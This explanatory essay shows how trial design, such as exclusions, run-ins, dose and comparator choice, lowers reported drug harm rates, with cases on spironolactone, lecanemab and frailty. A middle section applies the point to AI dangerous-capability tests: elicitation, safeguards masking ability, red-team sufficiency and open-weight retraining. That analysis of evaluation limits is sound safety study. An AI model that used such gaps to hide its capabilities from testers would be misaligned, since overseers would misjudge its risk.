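# How trial design lowers the harm rates that drug trials report, and how AI tests can understate what adversaries could do

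## How the design of a test sets the harm it finds

A randomised controlled trial is an experiment in which chance decides which treatment each patient gets. Regulators rely on such trials to decide whether a company may sell a drug, and doctors rely on them for much of what they know about its effects, including harms. But a trial measures the harm rate in particular patients, at a particular dose, compared with a particular alternative. The same drug would probably have a different harm rate in other patients or at another dose.

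Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. How dangerous a model appears depends partly on the model and partly on how hard the testers tried, what tools and computing power they gave it, and who wrote the prompts. A low figure in either field does not mean that anyone set out to get one. An investigator may keep frail patients out of a trial to avoid hurting them, but excluding them still lowers the trial's harm rate.

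### What counts as harm, and from when

Regulators and drug companies agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH defines an *adverse event* as any unfavourable medical occurrence, such as a broken ankle, in a participant who received the product under test, whether or not the product caused it. A *serious adverse event* is one that kills or threatens life, puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer, leaves a lasting disability, or is a birth defect.

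With a definition that wide, a count of events among patients on a drug means little by itself, because ill people taking dummy pills also have heart attacks. Investigators therefore need to give a second group of patients a *comparator*, which can be a placebo, another drug or standard care. They also need *randomisation*, which assigns participants to the groups by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. If the drug group then has more heart attacks than luck can explain, the drug is the likely cause.

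Before randomisation, investigators write *eligibility criteria*, the rules on who may enter the trial. Some trials then add a *run-in*, a period in which candidates take a pill and the investigators drop some of them. In a *placebo run-in* the pill is a dummy, and the people who leave are mostly those who forget to take it or who get better on it. In an *active run-in* the pill is a drug under study, so people who cannot tolerate that drug leave too. Investigators then randomise the remaining candidates and normally count harms from that point on.

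Anyone who drops out before randomisation is missing from both groups, so a trial can select its participants very narrowly and still make a fair comparison. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, eligibility criteria do not affect a trial's internal validity (whether the comparison inside the trial is sound) but are central to its external validity (whether the result applies to other people, such as patients in routine care, which is ordinary treatment outside a trial). Much of the disagreement over trial design seems to arise because one side is defending internal validity while the other is attacking external validity.

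Two heart trials described in *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), show why it matters when a trial starts counting harm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats in people who had recently had a heart attack. Every candidate first took an active drug, and only those whose extra beats fell far enough were randomised. Some candidates died during this screening. It was hard to tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths, because there was no control group and some people die after a recent heart attack anyway. In the follow-up trial, CAST II, the investigators compared the drug ethmosin with placebo during the screening phase. By the FDA's account, 19 people died on the drug and 1 on placebo, and the investigators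 stopped the trial early. The same 19 deaths could have happened in an ordinary run-in, which has no placebo group for comparison, and the trial's main count would have left them out.

Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, ask investigators to report harms from every period of a trial, including the run-in, because starting an unfamiliar drug differs from continuing one you already tolerate. A patient at a doctor's office is usually about to start a drug, while a trial that follows an active run-in measures what happens to people who continue taking it.

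### Absolute rates and relative risks

Researchers commonly state the harm found in a trial in two ways. The *absolute rate* is the share of a group that had the event, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the risk difference. The *relative risk* is one group's rate divided by the other's.

Relative risk and risk difference can leave very different impressions of the same data. Junqueira and colleagues reprint figures from a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug. Reactions at the injection site affected 86 of 4,717 people on the drug and 29 of 4,715 on placebo. The relative risk is 2.96, so the drug roughly tripled the risk, while the risk difference is about 12 extra people in every 1,000. Severe low blood sugar was less common on the drug, with 31 cases compared with 55 on placebo. The relative risk of 0.56 looks like a large protective effect, but the difference is about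 5 fewer people in every 1,000.

*CONSORT 2025* asks for both the risk difference and the relative risk, and neither is more honest than the other. The risk difference depends heavily on patients' baseline risk, which varies between populations, while the relative risk tends to vary less. Doctors whose patients are sicker than those in a trial can therefore roughly estimate their patients' risk on the drug by multiplying the trial's relative risk by the risk those patients already run. This works if the drug multiplies risk by the same factor in the people the investigators left out, which is often unknown.

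### Four choices and an invented drug

Investigators make four choices that can lower the harm they observe: whom to exclude, whether to hold a run-in period, what dose to give, and which comparator to use. The numbers that follow are invented to show how their effects combine.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 200 are susceptible to a certain adverse event. If everyone takes the drug at its usual dose, 40% of the susceptible patients and 5% of the other 800 will have the event. That is 80 plus 40 events, a rate of 12%, which is what doctors would see if they prescribed the drug to the whole group at that dose.

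Now suppose the eligibility criteria exclude 100 of the susceptible patients, perhaps because they have bad kidneys. The remaining 900 patients have 80 events, a rate of 8.9%. An active run-in then removes 60 of the remaining 100 susceptible patients because they feel unwell on the drug. The 840 patients left have 56 events, or 6.7%. Next, the investigators pick a lower dose, which halves every patient's risk and lowers the rate to 3.3%. Finally, they compare the drug with an older one that causes the event in 6.7% of the same patients, so the new drug looks half as harmful.

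No single step more than halved the rate, but together they cut it to just over a quarter of what it was. The 3.3% figure is accurate for those 840 people at that dose, but it is a mistake to apply it to the original 1,000 at the usual dose.

What happens to the relative risk depends on the placebo rate and the kind of susceptibility. In one version of the example, 2% of patients in both the susceptible group and the rest would have the event on placebo, so susceptible patients are at higher risk only when they take the drug. In another version, susceptible patients are already at high risk (20% would have the event on placebo, against 2.5% of other patients), and the usual dose of the drug doubles each patient's risk.

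| Situation | Patients | Events on the drug | Rate on the drug | Relative risk if the placebo rate is 2% for all | Relative risk if the usual dose doubles each patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, usual dose, placebo comparator | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| After exclusions | 900 | 80 | 8.9% | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| After the run-in | 840 | 56 | 6.7% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| At the lower dose | 840 | 28 | 3.3% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
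| With the older drug as comparator | 840 | 28 | 3.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Exclusion* lowers the absolute rate of harm when the people left out are at higher risk than those included. It lowers the relative risk only if the drug also multiplies the excluded people's risk by more than it multiplies other people's. In the doubling version, the relative risk stays at 2.0 while the absolute rate falls by almost half, and a doctor could safely use the rough repair. In the other version, the repair would badly understate the danger. Real drugs can fall anywhere between the two, and the trial's own data may not show where, because the patients needed to determine this were excluded.

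An active *run-in* screens people by how they react to the drug itself, so it is more likely than an age limit to remove the people whose risk the drug multiplies most. It therefore tends to lower both the relative and the absolute risk of harm. A placebo run-in might instead raise the harm if it removes people who skip their pills, because those who remain take more of the drug.

Changing the *dose* of the tested drug affects only the group that takes it, so both that group's absolute rate of harm and the relative risk change. Changing the *comparator* alters the comparison between groups but not the tested drug's own rate. Its effect is therefore the easiest of the four to detect, provided the investigators report the absolute rates and the reader checks them.

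### Why investigators choose such designs

The most obvious reason to exclude people from a trial is to avoid hurting them. *CONSORT 2025* lists excluding people who seem particularly vulnerable to harm among the typical and widely accepted criteria. If doctors already suspect that a drug is dangerous in kidney failure, it would be hard to justify giving it to a few hundred people with kidney failure to get a more representative average. Safety justifies some exclusions better than others. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites an analysis of 283 trial reports from leading medical journals, which found at least one poorly justified exclusion in 84% of them.

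Another reason is *statistical power*, the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the size of the effect it is meant to detect. If only a quarter of patients can respond to a drug, the average effect in a mixed group is a quarter of the effect among responders. The trial then needs about sixteen times as many people as one that enrolls only responders, a ratio the FDA also gives. Needing that many more people can prevent a trial from being run.

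Trials rarely have this kind of statistical power to detect harms. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000 and 500 people take it in a trial, there is about a 61% chance that none of them will be harmed. The investigators could then truthfully report zero cases of a harm that would affect thousands of people once millions took the drug.

*Enrichment* means choosing participants so that a drug's effect is easier to detect. The FDA guidance describes three types, which affect the harm a trial finds in quite different ways.

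One type of enrichment reduces variability unrelated to the drug. Investigators check that patients have the disease, prefer those with steady measurements, and look for people who will take their pills. In American hypertension trials of the 1960s and 1970s, candidates took placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce, and the investigators randomised only those whose urine glowed at two visits in a row. The FDA's list of generally accepted methods also includes leaving out patients who are unlikely to tolerate the drug and patients whose other illnesses would probably stop them from finishing. Excluding these patients is very nearly the same as lowering the harm that the trial observes. The agency warns that such trials can yield too little information about the elderly and about people who have several illnesses or take several medicines, and that it is not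 clear that unrelated illnesses interfere with measuring a drug's effect.

*Prognostic* enrichment means choosing patients who are likely to have the event that the drug should prevent. Cutting deaths from 10% to 5% is the same relative effect as cutting them from 1% to 0.5%, but the absolute effect is ten times larger and takes far fewer patients to show. An early trial of the heart-failure drug enalapril found a survival benefit with 253 very ill patients, while later trials in less ill patients needed between 2,000 and 4,000. Prognostic enrichment can also help in the search for harm, and the FDA recommends enrolling people at high risk of heart disease when the purpose is to rule out heart damage from a new diabetes drug. But the balance of benefit and harm can be worse for patients at lower risk than those in the trial. If a drug causes a dangerous bleed in 1% of patients, whatever their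 risk of death (another invented figure), that harm may be acceptable for a benefit of 5 percentage points but not for a benefit of half a point.

*Predictive* enrichment means choosing the patients who are most likely to respond. Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, acts on tumours with an excess of a protein called HER2, which make up about a quarter of breast cancers. It added roughly five months of life for patients with these tumours whose cancer had spread. The FDA estimates that the gain would have been under two months in an unselected group, and since the drug can damage the heart, approval might have been difficult. It is hard to object to selection here, because it spared most patients a toxic drug that would have done nothing for them.

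The FDA makes a good case for these designs but acknowledges that they can understate harm. Its example is carvedilol, a heart-failure drug. In two large trials, patients took the drug during a run-in before randomisation. Some left because they could not tolerate it, and some of those patients died. The benefit in the patients who went on to randomisation was real, but the FDA accepts that the results made carvedilol "seem better tolerated" than it would have been in patients starting it for the first time. It wants the drug's label to describe what happened in the screening period. The same concern has been raised about PARADIGM-HF, the trial that introduced sacubitril-valsartan, because candidates had to complete run-ins on active drugs.

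Run-ins can also be defended as a way of finding harm. *Run-in Periods* (Lais, 2026) makes this case with CAST. The patients in that trial had all responded well to the drugs, so the treatment had its best chance of working in them, yet by the FDA's figures the drugs still more than doubled their death rate. Lais argues that if a drug does harm under the most favorable conditions, there is little reason to use it under ordinary ones. This seems right. When a trial's design favors a drug, a finding of harm is more convincing, but a finding of no harm is less so.

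### Tests of what an AI model could help someone do

That asymmetry is much greater in AI testing. A *dangerous capability test* checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. If the model succeeds, even a clumsy test more or less settles that it has the ability. If it fails, the testers have to ask whether the model lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out.

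*Elicitation* is the work testers do to get the best performance an AI model can give, through better prompts, extra tools, more computing or further training. Testers limit that performance when they set an inference budget, the computing a model may use on one attempt. The model's *safeguards*, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harm, can limit it too. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it knows how.

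*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk once it is in use. The testers choose the measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a proxy task that resembles the real one, elicit the best performance they can on it, and use the result to estimate a ceiling for the real risk.

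A drug trial estimates the average risk across its patients, while a misuse test is meant to find the most that a capable adversary could achieve by any method open to them. If 1,000 people try to build a weapon with a model's help and one succeeds, the average success rate is 0.1%. A rate that low would be reassuring for most side effects, but in a misuse test the one success is the result that matters, because it shows what an adversary could achieve.

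A fair sample of patients can give a rate that is too high or too low, and the error shrinks as the trial grows. Testers who look for a maximum can try only some of the methods an adversary might try, so their best result can equal the true maximum or fall below it, but cannot exceed it unless there is a scoring mistake. Excluding people also distorts a maximum more than a rate. In the invented drug trial, excluding 100 of 1,000 patients lowered the harm rate by about a quarter. In the weapon example, excluding one particular person would remove the danger from the data.

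Testers therefore cannot establish an upper bound by measurement alone. They also need to argue that they were at least as capable as the people they worry about. Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of a red team (testers who play the attacker) with those of the real attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. This argument is reasonable, but it presumably would not cover a hostile state, and it assumes that the contractors' computing resources and tools matched the attackers'.

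Some AI testers borrow the medical method more directly. In an *uplift study*, they measure how much better people do a risky task with a model than without it, where those without it may use ordinary internet search. The result is usually an average across participants, but the concern is still what the most capable person outside the study could do with the model.

Test results can also become outdated. While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests whenever somebody finds a better way to prompt or train it. With an *open-weight model*, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and retrain it, adversaries can use the improvement before the developer can retest. A ceiling on what they could do with that model would have to hold against methods that nobody has invented yet, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can assemble a red team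 that matches the entire machine-learning research community.

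## Spironolactone: patients with kidney disease left out of the trial

As in the invented trial, the investigators in a real one, the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), left out patients with bad kidneys. They had a good medical reason, because spironolactone (sold as Aldactone) can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels in people whose kidneys work poorly. Few patients in the trial developed dangerously high potassium. Within two years of the trial's publication, doctors in Ontario were prescribing the drug to heart-failure patients more than four times as often as in 1994, and hospital admissions for high potassium had risen by a similar factor.

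### What the trial found

*The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (Pitt, Zannad and colleagues, 1999) reported a trial of 1,663 people with severe heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. Almost all of them already took an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart-failure drug. The investigators randomly assigned 822 to 25 mg of spironolactone a day and 841 to placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of 24 months, because the benefit was already clear. By then, 46% of the placebo group had died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group, or about one death prevented for every nine people treated. The paper's PubMed entry lists funding from outside the US government but doesn't name the funder.

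High blood potassium, or *hyperkalaemia*, can disturb the heart's rhythm and stop the heart. The kidneys normally clear surplus potassium into the urine, and the hormone aldosterone makes them clear more. Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, so more potassium stays in the blood. ACE inhibitors also raise potassium, by reducing the amount of aldosterone the body makes. Weak kidneys have little spare capacity to offset the effect of either drug, let alone both.

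The investigators therefore took several precautions, described in Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, part of the drug's prescribing information. They excluded anyone whose potassium was above 5.0 mEq/L, or whose creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was above 2.5 mg/dL or had recently risen by a quarter. They tested patients' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. Patients who could not tolerate 25 mg a day took it every other day instead, and investigators could raise the dose to 50 mg after eight weeks if there were no problems. The average daily dose at the end of the trial was 26 mg.

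*Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* (Villacorta and Villacorta, 2017) reports that, under these conditions, 14 patients on spironolactone (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%) had severe hyperkalaemia. The difference was not statistically significant, and Pitt and colleagues called the incidence "minimal" in both groups. But 24 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The relative risk was about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly 0.6 to 3.2, so RALES could not rule out a tripling of the risk even in the patients it admitted.

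RALES excluded people with very weak kidneys but included many whose kidneys were moderately weak. The median creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clean each minute, was 57 mL, compared with around 100 or more in a healthy young adult. *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a 2026 review, describes a later analysis of the RALES data in which patients with impaired or worsening kidney function had a higher risk of hyperkalaemia. The risk would probably be higher still in patients whose kidneys were too weak for the trial.

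### Ontario after publication

In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues linked prescription claims to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people in Ontario aged 66 or older, from 1994 through 2001. They used a time-series method, comparing what happened after the trial was published with what they expected from the earlier years, and counted the difference as extra. The method has no control group, so anything else that changed in late 1999 could be mistaken for an effect of the trial.

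The main results concern patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that there were 560 extra admissions for hyperkalaemia (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 extra hospital deaths (27 to 120) in 2001. Both intervals are wide, but neither is close to zero.

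The timing makes another explanation less likely. In *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a commentary from the French college of general-practice teachers (CNGE), Denis Pouchain notes that prescriptions, admissions and deaths were stable from 1994 until 1999, then all rose significantly within about three months of the trial's publication. He adds that the hospital data would miss people who died suddenly at home, either from high potassium or from heart failure that the drug might have prevented.

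Prescriptions rose by 115 per 1,000 patients and admissions by 8.6, which is roughly one extra admission for every 13 extra prescriptions. In RALES, one patient in 59 on the drug had severe hyperkalaemia over about two years. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first counts admissions per prescription and the second counts patients with high blood tests. Still, the gap is hard to explain unless the patients or their care differed from those in the trial.

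Juurlink and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure. This is only weak evidence that the drug did no good outside the trial. If every extra prescription had meant one more patient with the full RALES benefit, there would have been about 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients over two years. Nearly half of the placebo group in RALES died in that time. A fall of 13 from several hundred deaths per 1,000 would be hard to detect, unlike a fourfold rise in a rare kind of admission.

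### Older patients, often with weaker kidneys

The Ontario patients were 78 years old on average, 13 years older than those in RALES, and kidney function declines with age. Pouchain adds that 40% of them had diabetes, compared with 22% of RALES patients according to Pfizer, and that 15% took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which also raise potassium. He thinks many of the Ontario patients would not have qualified for RALES.

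It is harder to establish how many of them exceeded the creatinine limit. Pouchain writes that creatinine at the start of treatment was higher than in RALES, where it was about 1.2 mg/dL, but prescription claims and admission records do not normally contain blood results. Villacorta and Villacorta cite a firmer figure from a study of US prescribing before and after RALES, which found that spironolactone use rose sevenfold. In 31% of cases, doctors relying on RALES prescribed the drug to patients whose creatinine or potassium was above the limits the trial had set to keep such patients out.

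Many of the Ontario patients also had a different disease, mostly diastolic heart failure, in which the heart fills poorly. RALES had enrolled people whose hearts contracted poorly. A later trial, TOPCAT, tested spironolactone in people whose hearts still contracted fairly normally. *Spironolactone for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* reports that the drug did not significantly reduce deaths, and that hyperkalaemia affected 18.7% of patients who took it, compared with 9.1% on placebo. Patients like these were taking on the risk without the survival benefit that had made it worthwhile in RALES. Under TOPCAT's frequent monitoring, however, serious adverse events did not differ significantly between the two groups.

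### The reply from Scotland

Wei, Struthers and colleagues, in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010), suspected that doctors in their region, Tayside, were managing the risk better than doctors in Canada. They linked prescriptions, hospital admissions and blood tests in a population of about 400,000. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 by late 2001, an even steeper absolute rise than in Ontario.

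Admissions for hyperkalaemia did not rise, with three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001. An increase on Ontario's scale should have been visible even in such small numbers. If about a sixth of Tayside's population was over 65, the same excess would have meant nearly 30 more admissions a year. In the heart-failure group, the rate of potassium readings above 6 mmol/L fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients, while milder rises became more common across the region. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that doctors were catching the problem early.

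Doctors' potassium testing kept pace with their prescribing of spironolactone. In the first half of 1999, 1,018 patients on the drug had 5,246 potassium tests, and in the second half of 2001, 2,067 patients had 10,534. That is about five tests per patient in each six-month period, more than the RALES schedule required even in its busiest half-year. Some patients may still have gone untested, since people in hospital may have blood taken daily, which could raise the average.

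Still, the Scottish results do not show that spironolactone was as safe in practice as in the trial. The Scottish rate of 6.9 per 100 is several times the 2% in RALES, although the two studies may not have counted cases the same way. Wei and colleagues studied one region, did not adjust for other risk factors, and included younger patients, whom Juurlink and colleagues left out. Three of the five Scottish researchers had received fees from Pfizer, though Pfizer did not fund the study.

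Villacorta and Villacorta agree with the Scottish study and worry that the Ontario findings will frighten doctors into withholding a cheap, life-saving drug. Their concern is reasonable, since Wei and colleagues cite a US registry in which fewer than a third of eligible heart-failure patients received a drug of this type between 2005 and 2007.

### Exclusion, dose and monitoring

Ontario's rise had several possible causes, and the data don't show how many of the 560 admissions each one caused. Tayside's records help separate the causes because they show what happened when doctors followed only some of the trial's conditions.

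Excluding patients with poor kidney function from RALES mattered a great deal. Of 171 heart-failure patients in Tayside who developed a potassium level above 6 mmol/L on spironolactone, 130 (76%) had previously had a creatinine level above 220 µmol/L, almost exactly the RALES limit. So up to three-quarters of these cases occurred in people RALES would have excluded. The true share is probably lower, because some patients may have crossed the limit only after they started the drug. We also can't tell how much poor kidney function multiplied the risk without the same figure for patients whose potassium stayed normal.

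Leaving patients with kidney disease out of the trial kept its harm rate low, and it contributed to harm only when doctors gave these patients the drug anyway. A doctor who had read only the abstract would have seen "minimal" hyperkalaemia and no mention of a creatinine limit.

*Dose* probably mattered less. Roughly half of Tayside's heart-failure patients took more than 25 mg a day, and nearly a quarter took more than 50 mg, the highest dose RALES allowed. High doses were more common among people who developed hyperkalaemia (44%) than among spironolactone users generally (about a third). This is consistent with a higher risk at higher doses, but Tayside's doctors often prescribed more than the trial's dose and admissions did not rise.

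Monitoring seems to have made the difference, since Tayside's doctors prescribed outside both the kidney limit and the dose limit and still avoided Ontario's outcome. Pouchain thinks monitoring in ordinary practice was inadequate, but he relies on a separate study, and nobody has shown directly how often the Ontario patients had their blood tested. Myers (2000) told Canadian doctors in *A new treatment option for severe heart failure*, a short update in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that they must monitor potassium and creatinine closely when starting patients on the drug, but admissions were still high the following year.

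The 2% rate in RALES therefore applies to selected patients who took spironolactone and had scheduled blood tests. It holds in practice only if doctors select and test patients as the trial did, or compensate for being less strict about one by being stricter about the other. Serious adverse events tend to be more common in routine care than in trials, and Ontario is a dramatic example.

### Lecanemab: a trial that left out people prone to brain bleeds

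Doctors now face a similar problem with lecanemab (sold as Leqembi), an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. It can cause brain swelling and small bleeds. Most of these produce no symptoms and show up only on MRI, but some are fatal. In the main trial, Clarity AD, 898 people took the drug and 897 took placebo for 18 months. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US label as revised in July 2026, lists swelling in 13% of people on the drug and 2% on placebo, signs of bleeding in 17% and 9%, and bleeds wider than 1 cm in 0.7% and 0.1%.

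The investigators used MRI to exclude people whose brains were already prone to bleeding. They ruled out anyone with more than four microbleeds, an earlier bleed wider than 1 cm, traces of old blood on the brain's surface, brain swelling, or a malformed or bulging blood vessel. Most of these findings suggest that amyloid has weakened the walls of the brain's arteries, and an antibody that attacks amyloid seems most likely to cause a bleed in people with this damage.

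Regulators disagree on whether to carry these limits into practice. The FDA asks doctors to be cautious with such patients but bars outright only those with a serious allergy to the drug. The European Medicines Agency's label, the *Summary of Product Characteristics*, turns most of the MRI exclusions into prohibitions. It goes further than the trial by also barring people who take anticoagulants (drugs that stop blood clotting) and by not approving lecanemab for people with two copies of ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and these side effects. *Regulatory, clinical, and post-marketing challenges of lecanemab for Alzheimer's disease* (Marano, Da Cas and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in several countries. Britain's resemble Europe's, and Japan's fall between the American and European rules.

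| May they take lecanemab? | Clarity AD trial | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with more than four microbleeds or other MRI signs of fragile arteries | No | Yes, with caution | No | No |
| People on anticoagulants | Yes, on a stable dose | Yes, with caution | No | Yes, with caution |
| People with two copies of ApoE ε4 | Yes | Yes, with a boxed warning | No | Yes, under strict monitoring |

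The European label also shows how excluding patients lowers a harm rate. When the agency left the 141 people with two copies of ApoE ε4 out of the drug group's figures, the rate of swelling fell from 13% to 9%, and that of large bleeds from 0.7% to 0.5%. The trial has very little data on people taking anticoagulants. Two of the 79 people who took one alongside lecanemab had a large bleed, a worrying 2.5%, but with only two cases the true rate could be far lower or several times higher.

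So far, clinics have mostly reported rates close to or below the trial's. *Lecanemab Treatment in a Specialty Memory Clinic* (Paczynski, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) followed patients at Washington University in St. Louis. According to the review *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, 29 of 194 patients (15%) had swelling and another 13 had bleeding alone. Eleven had symptoms, and nobody had a large bleed or died.

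*Clinical evidence and biological considerations in the clinical use of lecanemab* (Honig, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 190 people treated with lecanemab at Columbia University according to the US label, without the trial's additional exclusions. This makes it the most useful test of what happens when those exclusions are lifted. Swelling occurred in 10.6%, and two patients had symptoms. One of them, who had two copies of ApoE ε4, died during treatment for continuous seizures. Honig and colleagues conclude that practice may not differ much from the trial and that doctors should not put up further barriers. But they do not report how many patients had the MRI findings that the trial ruled out, so their low rates may come mostly from people who would have qualified for the trial.

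The largest series comes from Japan, where the regulator requires the maker to follow every patient. *Interim analysis of all-case post-marketing surveillance study in Japan* (Iwata, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,672 people given lecanemab, over about six months. Swelling occurred in 3.0% and signs of bleeding in 5.2%, and two people had large bleeds. These rates are much lower than those in the Clarity AD trial, partly because the trial lasted three times as long and counted every event, while the Japanese doctors reported only events that they thought the drug might have caused. Asian participants in Clarity AD also had less swelling (6.2%) than the trial's participants as a whole. The companies that sell lecanemab paid for the surveillance.

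Some clinic studies can also miss harms at the start of treatment, when much of the danger falls. The St. Louis figures cover people who had received at least four infusions. *Real-World Use of Lecanemab in Patients With Early Alzheimer's Disease*, a study of medical charts from US neurology clinics, required at least seven. Much like an active run-in, such a minimum excludes anyone who stopped early after a bad reaction. In a safety notice, the FDA (2025) described 101 reported cases of serious swelling, 65 of them before the fifth infusion, and six early deaths. Under the label at the time, the first routine scan after the start of treatment came just before the fifth infusion. The agency added one before the third but did not change who may have the drug.

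Nobody can calculate a harm rate from reports to the FDA, because nobody knows how many treated patients went unreported or whether the drug caused each event. Clinic studies can provide a rate, but few include the patients who matter most here. In the US chart study, 89% of patients had no microbleeds when they started. Yet Marano and colleagues note that in St. Louis, bleeding was more common in patients who had more microbleeds before treatment. Similarly, hyperkalaemia in RALES was more common in patients whose kidneys were weak but still within the trial's limit.

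## Frail patients and patients with several illnesses: 483 trials compared with routine care

A blood test can identify many of the patients most at risk from spironolactone, and an MRI scan can identify many of those most at risk from lecanemab. Frailty is harder to detect and matters for almost every drug. Frail people have lost physical reserve, usually with age, so an infection or a new medicine can start a decline that a stronger person would avoid. People with several illnesses run a similar risk because their illnesses and medicines can interact. Investigators rarely report how many participants were frail or had other illnesses, but they do report serious adverse events. Peter Hanlon and colleagues at the University of Glasgow have used those counts to estimate how far trial participants differ from ordinary patients.

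### How many serious events a trial should have

An emergency hospital admission or a death counts as a serious adverse event, whatever the cause. So if trial participants are like other patients with the same condition, they should have emergency admissions and deaths at about the same rates.

Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, applied this idea to 483 drug trials with 636,267 participants, covering 21 conditions. They compared the trials with the health records of 2.3 million people in Wales. They counted how many Welsh patients with each condition had an urgent admission or died over roughly six months (about the length of a typical trial), and estimated a rate for men and women of every age. They then used the average age, spread of ages and age limits in a public registry to estimate how many men and women of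 each age had entered each trial. They applied the Welsh rates to those people for the length of the trial to get the expected number of serious adverse events. The *observed-to-expected ratio* is the observed number divided by the expected number.

In an invented example, a six-month trial of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, enrols 600 people aged 65 and 400 aged 75. In routine care, 20% of patients aged 65 and 30% of those aged 75 go into hospital or die each year. At those rates, 60 people in each age group would do so over six months, or 120 in all. If 72 participants have a serious adverse event, the ratio is 72 divided by 120, or 0.60.

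The real ratio for COPD trials was also 0.60, the median across the 21 conditions. Eighteen conditions had a ratio below 1, and for 12 of them the whole 95% interval was below 1.

| Condition | Trials | Observed-to-expected ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 3 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| Parkinson's disease | 14 | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.55 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 173 | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
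| COPD | 94 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 7 | 0.87 | 0.58 to 1.29 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 2 | 1.12 | 0.39 to 3.67 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 1.13 | 0.39 to 3.07 |
| Blood clots (thromboembolism) | 4 | 1.85 | 0.51 to 5.80 |

The dementia figure is the most striking, but it comes from only three trials, and the three ratios above 1 are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. The diabetes figure is much more reliable, although the ratios varied widely among trials. Some diabetes trials had ratios close to 1, and many of those had enrolled people with kidney disease or a high risk of heart disease.

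### Other reasons for a low ratio

Participants may get better care in a trial than they would outside it, which would keep some of them out of hospital. That probably explains part of the gap, but it could explain the whole gap in diabetes only if taking part in a trial prevented more than half of all urgent admissions and deaths.

Investigators may also fail to report some events, although reporting is a legal requirement for drug approval. The trials counted some events that the Welsh figures left out, such as lasting disability, which should raise the ratio. The ratio also did not seem to depend on whether a trial had a UK site, which makes it less likely that Welsh hospitals just admit more people.

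A more serious weakness is that the Welsh comparison group included everyone with the condition, even people whose doctors would never have given them the drug. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials*, an earlier study by Hanlon, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), avoided this problem by comparing 110 trials of blood-pressure drugs with 56,036 Welsh patients who were starting similar drugs. It reported ratios of expected to observed serious adverse events of 4.23 for ordinary trials and 4.76 for trials that admitted only people aged 60 or over. Expressed as observed to expected, as in the later study, these are about 0.24 and 0.21. The trials in older people had more serious adverse events than the ordinary ones, but they fell just as far short of the number expected for their participants' ages.

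The fourfold gap may be an overestimate, however. The published totals work out at about 16 admissions or deaths per 100 Welsh patients a year, which is about 1.5 times the median of 11 serious adverse events per 100 participants a year in the ordinary trials. A median and a pooled ratio need not agree, but the Welsh patients were about five years older than the participants in a typical ordinary trial, so adjusting for age should have made the gap smaller than this. The direction of the result is safer to rely on than its size.

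### Illnesses and frailty

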